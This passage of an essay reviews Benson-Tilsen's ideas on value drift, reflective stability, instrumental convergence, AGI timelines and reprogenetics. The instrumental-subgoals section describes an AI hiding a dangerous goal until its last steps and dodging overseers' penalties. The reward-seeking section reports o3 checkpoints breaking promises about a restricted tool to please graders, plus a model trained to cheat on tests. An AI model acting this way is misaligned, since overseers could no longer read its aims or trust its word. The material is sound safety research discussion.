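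The rule has greater drawbacks when the consequences are hard to describe in old terms, which is likely in the areas where people most want new understanding. It also depends on an accurate description of the consequences, and only the part of the mind with the new understanding can supply one. A mind can check some of these descriptions by rediscovering the results for itself, but that is slow and may miss something. So the suggestion makes the dilemma less severe but doesn't remove it.

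The dilemma is also a matter of degree. If Benson-Tilsen is right that most people who learn quantum mechanics keep it apart from their everyday thinking, a person can hold radical new understanding with little drift or conflict. He guessed that human values must somehow be compatible with integrating new understanding, and that alignment is mainly a question of how to do it.

### Telopheme, telophore and telotect

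If values can shift when a mind learns, what would have to stay the same for the mind to keep its goal? In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), Benson-Tilsen objects to talk of putting a goal "into" an agent, as if every agent had a slot for one. He asks what else must be true of an agent for the thing in the slot to work as a goal. He coins three words for the parts of the answer and explains them using an idealised, all-powerful agent with a utility function.

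The telopheme is what specifies the mind's ultimate effects. For this agent, it is the utility function. The function is compact compared with the behaviour it produces, and anyone who understands the agent can see that the world will end up in the state the function ranks highest. People could redirect the agent by writing a new function if they could translate their own descriptions of the world into the agent's. Benson-Tilsen calls that condition a "big if", and de Blanc's corridor example shows why such a translation is difficult.

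The telophore is the minimal structure that makes the telopheme effective. Without it, a utility function is just text that doesn't affect what the agent does. The telophore includes more than the agent's decision procedure, because the agent also needs to predict what its actions will do. But it doesn't include every fact the agent knows. An observer only needs to know that the agent's predictions will be correct, and can sometimes know this from how the agent learns, just as one can trust a theorem prover to reach valid conclusions without knowing what they will be. If a person can modify a mind however they like, the telophore includes that person too, since the mind's goal lasts only as long as the person doesn't change it.

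The telotect is whatever builds both of these. Evolution, for example, is part of the telotect of human beings. A case from decision theory shows how the telotect differs from the telophore. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an action only by what the action physically causes. In Newcomb's problem, it takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what a predictor has already put in the sealed one. But if it expects to meet such predictors in future, then by its own standard it should rewrite itself now as an agent that takes only the sealed box, because the predictors will foresee this and fill the box.

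After the rewrite, the agent still pursues the same utility function but no longer uses causal decision theory. Causal decision theory was therefore never part of the telophore, though it was a main part of the telotect because it created the procedure that replaced it. Benson-Tilsen draws the general lesson that one can find the structure that sustains a goal by looking for what the mind leaves alone when it changes itself.

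He later added two notes that weaken the scheme. In one, he says he originally assigned an agent's way of resolving an ontological crisis to the telotect, but now thinks a preference about how to resolve such ambiguities is part of what the agent wants, so it belongs to the telopheme. If that preference can only operate by drawing on the whole mind, he writes, "then the telopheme idea is just confused", because no separate element specifies the goal. In the other note, he says the telopheme and telophore are not well separated.

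In the comments he went further, saying that the concepts as he had laid them out "don't really work". He gave the example of picking blueberries. To want blueberries he has to be able to refer to them, and he learned to do that partly by seeing and handling them, so his eyes and hands, or something that plays the same role, help make the wish what it is. The three words are still useful for describing the idealised agent, but even their inventor can't say where one ends and the next begins in a human mind.

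### Which goals last

In a short post on the Alignment Forum, Benson-Tilsen gives a more direct argument about lasting goals. It does not depend on those distinctions, and he thinks the alignment field has never understood it. It runs as follows:

1. A highly capable mind has a source of knowledge.
2. Gaining that knowledge changes the mind deeply.
3. A lot of deep change implies that strong pursuits of goals are acting on everything in the mind.
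4. Under such pressure, no property, constraint or architecture lasts unless something makes it last.
5. Anyone who wants a property to last, such as "this machine doesn't kill all humans", therefore has to know what kinds of thing can last, and most kinds can't.
6. The elements that last and help to determine the mind's goals must do so in a way that keeps them in place.

This last condition is reflective stability. In the discussion that followed, Benson-Tilsen considered a program that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its beliefs change constantly, but its update rule seems perfectly stable. He does not think this solves the problem, because he expects a very capable mind to outgrow whatever its designers wrote down as its core. However, he guesses that whatever determines the mind's ultimate effects would eventually become stable.

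Thomas Kwa replied that the argument was not clear enough to analyse, especially steps 2 and 3. Step 2 has some support from *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (2022), where Benson-Tilsen argues that a mind able to do an extremely hard task will probably keep growing, because it would be a coincidence if the methods that got it there stopped working at just that level. Kwa's criticism of step 3 is harder to answer, since a training process run by people can also change a mind deeply, and it is not obvious that strong goals must then be acting on every part of the mind.

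Seth Herd accepts the problem and thinks most people working on current AI systems overlook it. An AGI that keeps learning might conclude, for instance, that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds too. Herd thinks the usual answer, often left unstated, is that people will stay in charge of how the AGI updates its goals and beliefs, and he considers this viable. That would leave fewer things that have to last, but the AGI's willingness to accept correction would still be one of them, so steps 4 and 5 apply to it.

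Jan Kulveit considered general pressures that shape all minds. Computation and connections use resources, which favours compressed representations and separate modules. Growing a single mind eventually brings diminishing returns, which favours many specialised minds that trade with one another. Benson-Tilsen had objected that describing an agent as a hierarchy of smaller agents leaves agency unexplained, like explaining a car by treating each wheel as a smaller car. Kulveit's pressures give reasons to expect some features of minds to last, but those features concern how a mind is organised, and a modular mind could have almost any goal.

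### Reading aims into past behaviour

People also change what they want as they learn. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), Benson-Tilsen hypothesizes that they interpret their past behaviour as if a coherent agent had produced it, infer what that agent was trying to achieve, and adopt that as a goal. They then pursue the goal more deliberately and interpret their new behaviour in the same way. The process starts from built-in tendencies such as hunger, pain and an interest in faces. This might explain how evolution produced creatures with abstract aims, even though it cannot write a concept like "avoid death" directly into a brain.

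Infants, for example, pay special attention to snakes and spiders but do not clearly fear them, whereas many adults do. Perhaps children notice that these animals hold their attention, infer that they must be important, and guess that they are dangerous. But Benson-Tilsen points out that a child could equally infer that snakes are good to eat, and that infants are also fascinated by faces without coming to see them as threats. The hypothesis needs a rule for choosing between interpretations, much as de Blanc's agent needed one for the middle square, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't have one.

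Experiments on persuasion give mixed evidence for the hypothesis. People who have displayed a small sign in support of a cause are much more likely to agree later to a large, ugly one, as if they had concluded that the cause mattered to them. In other studies, people who have done something good then feel free to do the opposite. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which is similar to the hypothesis, also has evidence for and against it. Benson-Tilsen suggests testing whether people still act on their values when nobody is watching. They should be less likely to if they took on those values only to impress others, whereas aims they have actually adopted should persist.

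A commenter looked for counterexamples, meaning complex behaviour that serves a person's goals but that the person could not have predicted from their own past. First courtship seemed to qualify, though people may learn it by copying others. Homosexual relationships in the 1800s and Christopher Thomas Knight's move to the woods to live alone were better candidates, since neither had obvious models to imitate. Benson-Tilsen replied that courtship could grow out of smaller steps, in which someone enjoys a person's company, seeks more of it, and comes to see a life together as what they were after. He thought the same might be true of homosexual relationships in the 1800s.

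The reply is plausible, but it shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, because almost any goal has some earlier behaviour that could have suggested it. Another commenter saw the process as ordinary inference applied to questions of value, and thought describing it in terms of goals was too narrow. Benson-Tilsen lists as an open question whether the hypothesis makes concrete, testable predictions.

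### How shared subgoals hide ultimate ends

It is also hard to infer a mind's aims from its behaviour because minds with different aims often do the same things. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions. An agent can act in every region, and its actions consume or produce resources that it can use elsewhere. Its utility is the sum of a score for each region. They showed that an agent that does not care what happens in a region still has reason to strip it of resources, if it gains more than it uses and the resources help it somewhere it does care about. Agents with very different utility functions would therefore treat that region the same way.

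In a December 2022 essay, Benson-Tilsen considered what this means for someone watching such an agent. A person who sees a farmer plough, sow and weed can be confident that the farmer wants crops, but can't tell whether the farmer means to eat or sell them. Wanting money reveals even less about an agent's purpose, because money can be exchanged for so many things. Mathematical ideas are similar, since agents with all sorts of purposes need the same ones.

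The subgoals that an agent holds tend to be ones that many other agents also hold. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a well-known puzzle about buses. If buses arrive at random, six minutes apart on average, about 37 per cent of them follow a gap longer than six minutes and are crowded. But those buses pick up about 74 per cent of the passengers, because more people arrive during the long gaps.

An agent could therefore get most of the way to a dangerous goal while doing almost only what a harmless agent would also do. Most of the work in an ambitious project may be gaining knowledge and resources, and the agent could leave the steps that reveal its goal until last. If overseers penalise behaviour that looks dangerous, the agent may find another route to the same goal, perhaps by copying the strategy of an agent they would approve of.

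Actions can still give some clues about a mind's goals. A traveller who changes a few hundred dollars into local currency probably plans to make small purchases nearby. A farmer who grows crops that a hated regime is sure to seize evidently does not put starving that regime first. Benson-Tilsen only suspects that a mind can get very far toward most goals by pursuing just the subgoals they share, and he does not estimate how far.

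### Separating motives by experiment

An experimenter can learn more about a mind's goals by changing what it believes than by only watching it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model whose goal is to do what they intend behaves the same as one whose goal is to please the grader.

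To separate the two, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of the same model. They trained one on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward a certain feature and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained the other on documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured how often the first copy's outputs show the feature, minus how often the second copy's do. If the feature became more common only because the documents mentioned it, both copies would use it more and the difference would stay near zero. The researchers used training rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

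They applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. One feature was a choice between two equivalent ways of writing a loop in Python. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), averages results for three such features over 14 coding evaluations. Later versions favored the grader more, while their preferences between the other authorities changed fairly little.

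In another test, with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

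The late model's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests scored 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and in short programming tasks the method correctly identified which of these each model favoured.

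This is good evidence that researchers can tell apart motives that ordinarily produce the same behaviour, at least when they know which motives to compare. It does not show that they can identify a model's ultimate ends, which are Benson-Tilsen's concern. Many different aims would share the subgoal of gaining a grader's approval. A model may value that approval for itself, or may seek it to avoid modification and pursue some other goal later, and Højmark and colleagues note that their measure does not distinguish between these cases.

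The trend may not hold for every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

For a trained model, the training process is a large part of the telotect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

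A trait can also spread without earning reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depends only on the quality of an action. Training makes a separate trait more common if it appears more often among the better actions, and less common if it appears more often among the worse ones. If none of the available actions displays the trait, training cannot change how common it is. By the same logic, training would not correct a goal that makes no difference to a model's behaviour during training.

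## AGI timelines and the case for raising human intelligence

If alignment depends on concepts that nobody has yet, someone has to find them before AGI arrives. Benson-Tilsen thinks people as they are now will probably fail, but that much more capable people would have a better chance. He also thinks AGI may be decades away, or that governments could delay it. He therefore favours strong human intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence to or beyond the level of today's most capable people. In a 2026 comment under his forum name, TsviBT, he wrote that more brainpower would give people a better chance at alignment, "though maybe not a high chance".

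### When he expects AGI

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen gave a 3 to 10 per cent chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years, and another 40 to 45 per cent over the 45 years or so after that. His median was about 2075, and he said these numbers were little more than guesses. Spreading the 40 to 45 per cent evenly over the 45 years gives a 14 to 27 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. He used "AGI" to mean a system that figures out how to figure things out and can then reshape the world as humanity has, so a chatbot that is useful at many tasks does not count.

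In July 2025 Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the leading labs' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4 per cent. His August 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for his plans to help makes a weaker claim. It argues against being more than about 80 per cent confident of AGI within 15 years, and someone who thought AGI more likely than not by 2041 could agree with that.

Others expect AGI much sooner. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Benson-Tilsen, the researcher Abram Demski gave a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) expected AGI in 5 to 20 years, and AI far beyond human ability 1 to 10 years after that. Even the commenter's latest date for AGI is decades before Benson-Tilsen's median.

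### Can language models create concepts?

Benson-Tilsen's long timelines depend on his view of large language models. He thinks their concepts are fixed and partial, so a model can combine them in new ways but does not rework them to fit a new context as a person does. He attributes the models' rapid progress mainly to copying, since people had already formed the concepts and written down the results for the models to absorb. On this view, progress so far is weak evidence about whether anyone has found the algorithms that let a mind form concepts for itself.

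In his debate with Demski, Benson-Tilsen distinguished getting an idea "originarily", by working it out, from copying it. A child mostly works out the concept of a chair alone and later attaches the word to it. He thought language models did not work out ideas this way, and expected that finding the missing algorithms would take several insights of a kind that even a genius has only a few times.

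Demski replied that the labs had already changed their methods twice. A model that only imitates text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to whatever can be tested, which may be far beyond human performance. Demski also pointed to models that reached the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using about as much text as a person encounters. Benson-Tilsen thought this only showed that models trained on less data were much worse.

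Benson-Tilsen and Demski came closest to a shared crux when they discussed training data. Benson-Tilsen argued that mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts and discarded ideas, so the data doesn't show models how discovery works. Demski thought models could learn enough of the habits of discovery anyway, and that they would have to invent new abstractions while reasoning to keep improving at proofs. He also doubted that this mattered for timelines, because AI that was merely good at programming could speed up AI research, and the researchers could try again after every failure.

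A commenter on the 2026 *FAQ* challenged the copying explanation more directly. In reinforcement learning, people can set a problem without knowing how to solve it, so a model may learn skills that none of them had. The commenter thought the missing step was for models to set their own problems of this kind, and expected this within a few years, though the resulting self-improvement might be slow. Benson-Tilsen found this fairly plausible but expected progress to stall repeatedly.

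### The mathematics of 2026

Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed in 2025 that models did badly on truly novel tasks. Demski reported that when he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the proof usually had a basic logical error, often because it assumed what it was supposed to prove. That description soon went out of date. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that an AI model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939 about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) listed more results from that year. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in discrete geometry, and in August it published ten new mathematical results from its latest model.

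Benson-Tilsen's replies about AI mathematics concern earlier and smaller results, such as solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. He calls a problem "algebraic" to the extent that one can solve it by working through existing concepts, and he expects AI to do very well on such problems. He would be more impressed if AI came up with many concepts that mathematicians found interesting and used in further theory. He had proposed this as a test in the comments on his 2023 essay. The two other tests he proposed there were doing insightful science unaided and matching the language models of the time with 1/300 of the training data.

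A counterexample can be algebraic in this sense, because someone may find it by combining known constructions in an unexpected way. A disproof like the one OpenAI announced in May is therefore weak evidence that a model can form new concepts.

The mathematician Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's distinction. Collas accepts that language models now refute long-standing conjectures and solve long-open problems, but holds that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. Yet if a system can settle such problems without forming new concepts, it may be able to find the missing algorithms for AGI that way too. To keep his long timelines, Benson-Tilsen would need a reason to think those algorithms are less algebraic than the long-open problems AI has already solved.

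He argues against expecting runaway self-improvement as soon as AI can help build better AI. In the collection of short posts that includes *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, he compares AI research to computer games in which each upgrade seems to unlock endless growth but soon reaches its limit, leaving the player stuck at a slightly higher level. He admits that the comparison will eventually fail, so it is more a reason to doubt that any one breakthrough will lead to runaway improvement than to expect decades of delay.

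### What a pause would be for

In *New cause area* (2026), Benson-Tilsen calls a pause in AGI development the top priority. If AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, he sees few other ways for humanity to survive. But he thinks a pause would only delay AGI. He distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and may need only ordinary computers. Governments can detect and restrict Red research far more easily, so Blue research would continue and make a pause harder to maintain over time. People would need a lasting solution before the pause failed.

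As evidence that bans can come early, Benson-Tilsen has listed technologies that countries prohibited before anyone used them, including military bases on the Moon, nuclear missiles in orbit and blinding laser weapons. Commenters objected that countries gave up little by signing the treaties, because orbiting missiles have little military value when submarines work better. He replied that manufacturers had blinding lasers ready to deploy when the ban came. He does not claim that banning AGI would be easy, and the list gives little reason to think so, since companies expect AGI to be enormously profitable.

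### Why he favours reprogenetics

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen compares ways to produce people who could solve the problem.

| Method | What it would do | Main difficulties he sees |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Simulate a scanned brain on a computer and improve it | Nobody understands the slower processes in neurons, and partial success could produce dangerous AI |
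| Adult gene editing | Change genes in the brain cells of living adults | Editing tools are hard to deliver and damage DNA; the gain is at most about 30 to 45 IQ points |
| Signalling molecules | Reactivate childlike learning in adult brains | Some of that ability may be gone for good |
| Brain implants | Connect distant brain areas, or two people's brains | A large effect may need over a million connections, against fewer than 10,000 now, and electrodes kill neurons |
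| Neural transplants | Add over 100 million laboratory-grown neurons | The surgery is risky and the new cells may not integrate |
| Better tools and institutions | Support thinking from outside | People cannot observe thinking well enough to find and fix its faults |
| Germline engineering | Start a pregnancy from a cell with many gene variants linked to high intelligence | Researchers cannot yet reliably give the cell the chemical marks on its DNA that healthy development requires, and the child has to grow up |

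Germline engineering is the strongest form of reprogenetics, the use of genetics and reproductive technology to let parents make genomic choices for future children. Benson-Tilsen prefers it because billions of people already differ in their genes and abilities, and researchers can learn from them which variants are associated with high intelligence. Each trial of an adult treatment, by contrast, might take a year or more and yield one data point. Reprogenetics would also share most of its technology with efforts to prevent disease, which many more parents want, and clinics could offer it to people who already use IVF.

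He would probably switch to adult methods if they had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He would also welcome weaker methods, but in another *FAQ* he argues that the hard part is finding good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all. Once researchers have that, they can probably strengthen the method.

### How much embryo selection could achieve

Some companies already offer the simplest form of reprogenetics. They test several IVF embryos and give each a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain is i × r × σ, where i is how far the highest of n embryos' scores is expected to exceed their average, in standard deviations of the score, r is the correlation between score and trait among siblings, and σ is the trait's standard deviation among siblings.

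For ten embryos, i is about 1.54. Benson-Tilsen's overview cites a score that explains just over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which gives an r of about 0.35. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, then σ is about 10.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. The expected gain is 1.54 × 0.35 × 10.6, or a little under 6 points.

This is probably too high for that score, because the 12 per cent was not measured among siblings. A score can predict differences between families partly by picking up differences in upbringing, but siblings share an upbringing. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the weaker scores of that time.

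More embryos would not help much. Under the same assumptions, a hundred embryos would give about 9 points and a thousand about 12, but Benson-Tilsen wants at least 50, so he looks to methods that select repeatedly. In iterated meiotic selection, technicians would make cells divide in the laboratory as they do when forming eggs and sperm, keep the best results, combine them and repeat. Other methods would assemble the best chromosomes from several cells, or make many edits in succession.

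He estimates that iterated meiotic selection could raise the score by more than 10 standard deviations for very roughly $100,000, if someone develops the laboratory technique. If the score has a correlation of one third with IQ, that would add about 50 IQ points. In 2024 his goal was to have many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above the mean, a level reached by about one person in a trillion. His more recent target is to let parents have children with an expected IQ of about 175, which is five standard deviations above the mean. For average parents, that would take 15 standard deviations of selection with today's score, or a considerably better score.

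### The Berkeley Genomics Project

Benson-Tilsen pursues this work through the Berkeley Genomics Project, which tries to speed up reprogenetics by recruiting researchers, describing useful projects and proposing standards for the field. He is also trying to set up an independent academic body to check companies' claims about their predictors. The project seeks donations, and he says several funders have declined to fund reprogenetics because they expect AGI too soon. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, has run a grant round that was open to human intelligence amplification, and he published a list of projects he would like to see in it.

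Benson-Tilsen organises the annual Reproductive Frontiers Summit in Berkeley, held in June in 2025 and 2026. Stephen Hsu, who founded the first company to offer polygenic embryo screening, spoke in 2025. The 2026 programme included Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that predicts embryos' IQs. A forum user worried that discussions of racial differences would take over the event. Benson-Tilsen answered that the subject was off-topic and that he would reject talks on it and probably remove anyone who advocated racist policies. He said he would not screen attendees for their private views but would refuse a few specific people in advance.

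### Would the children grow up in time?

Benson-Tilsen has guessed that strong reprogenetics might be technically possible in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding. If the first children then needed 20 years to grow up, they would start work in the early to mid-2050s. His 2023 estimates give roughly a three-in-four chance that AGI would not have arrived by then. By Demski's estimate, AGI will more likely than not have arrived over 20 years before those children start work.

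He argues that the effort is worthwhile even on shorter timelines. Suppose that each year, if AGI has not yet arrived, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will, which gives a median under 14 years. The chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is then about 5 per cent. Making the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore avert a 5 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the risk averted is about 1 per cent.

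The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that more intelligent people would certainly solve the problem and that present efforts could bring this forward by ten years. If these people had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the benefits would fall to 1 per cent and 0.2 per cent. In the first case there is also an 87 per cent chance that AGI comes before year 40, and then the plan could not help. A pause would improve these odds, so he treats a pause and raising human intelligence as complementary.

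A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post about planning for many possible AGI arrival dates, thinks most people should still focus on the near term, because there is more to gain in dangerous situations and people have better information for planning the next few years. Benson-Tilsen responds to this sort of argument that if everyone funds only what seems most urgent, slow projects get nothing, and that one more person adds far more to a field with a handful of workers than to one with thousands. That justifies some investment in reprogenetics even from people who expect AGI soon, but not a large share of the total.

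### Would smarter people build AGI sooner?

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen starts with a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AGI, and it would be a coincidence if the present level were the safest, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. He adds that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, just as building a working reactor takes more knowledge than building one that melts down. More intelligent people might also provide the cures and inventions that people want from AGI, and might see its dangers more clearly.

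*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the opposing arguments, some of them strong. Blue research depends heavily on new ideas, so more intelligent people would help it a great deal. They would help regulation less, because it depends more on time and persuasion. AI researchers can run many experiments in parallel and combine the results, whereas alignment researchers often have to understand one difficulty before they can address the next. Alignment research may also depend more on patience and judgement, which IQ measures poorly. AI companies also offer money and status.

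A commenter pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risks of AI, which may mean that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and said he was still thinking it through, but he expects to conclude that raising intelligence remains valuable and that upbringing, culture and other traits matter too. The objection weakens his hope that more intelligent people would recognise the danger for themselves, since the leading AI labs already employ many very intelligent people who know the arguments. His case is stronger where the obstacle is purely intellectual, as he believes it is in alignment.

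### Medical safety and the limits of prediction

A commenter on the 2026 FAQ warned that geneticists have measured small effects one at a time, and that nobody knows what happens when one person has hundreds of them. Harmful side effects might take decades to appear. Benson-Tilsen agrees that pushing any trait too far would be dangerous, for example by making the brain too large, and expects safety to limit how strong the methods become.

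He cites a 2026 paper in *Nature*, *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, as evidence that the effects add up normally to about two standard deviations from the mean. Another commenter summarised the paper as finding that rare variants with large effects dominate beyond that range. Benson-Tilsen's target is five standard deviations, so the evidence supports a modest increase much better than the one he wants. Very few people in the existing data are anywhere near that target, which also casts doubt on his claim that reprogenetics probably needs no testing of the complete process in people because the data already exist in nature. He says he is investigating how far the genetic effects can be expected to hold at that level.

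### Access, eugenics and the law

Expensive treatments could give rich families a lasting advantage. Benson-Tilsen expects costs to fall once researchers have worked out the methods, and argues that society has a strong interest in equal access. Lower prices alone would not make access equal, because scores developed from one ancestry group's data predict less well in others. He wants funding for research to correct this. Another commenter raised the concern that, with widespread access, parents could come to feel obliged to use the technology, or decide not to have children if they can't afford it.

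Critics also compare reprogenetics to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which overpromised, appealed to prejudice and led to forced sterilisation. Benson-Tilsen answers that eugenicists wanted an authority to decide which traits were good, whereas he wants parents to decide, a position he calls genomic emancipation. He accepts that social pressure could narrow their choices and that an authoritarian state might breed for obedience. One critic wanted a detailed argument that reprogenetics would go better than eugenics did. Benson-Tilsen instead proposed laws, professional norms and independent audits, and said that nobody could predict the result in detail. These measures might restrain clinics in a liberal democracy but would do little to stop a government that wanted to misuse the technology.

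Future children cannot consent to any of this. Benson-Tilsen replies that children cannot consent to their parents' other choices either, and that clinics should collect the views of the first generation as they grow up and share those views with later parents.

Many countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos. Benson-Tilsen expects the law to change as the component technologies prove safe, as it has for other practices that were once illegal or stigmatised. Some of his preferred methods select DNA without editing it, though they may depend on eggs or sperm made in the laboratory, which raise other legal questions. He notes that China cracked down on embryo editing, apparently in response to international pressure, after the scientist He Jiankui used it to produce babies. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that pressure can prevent abuses, but the same pressure could delay the technology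 his plan depends on.
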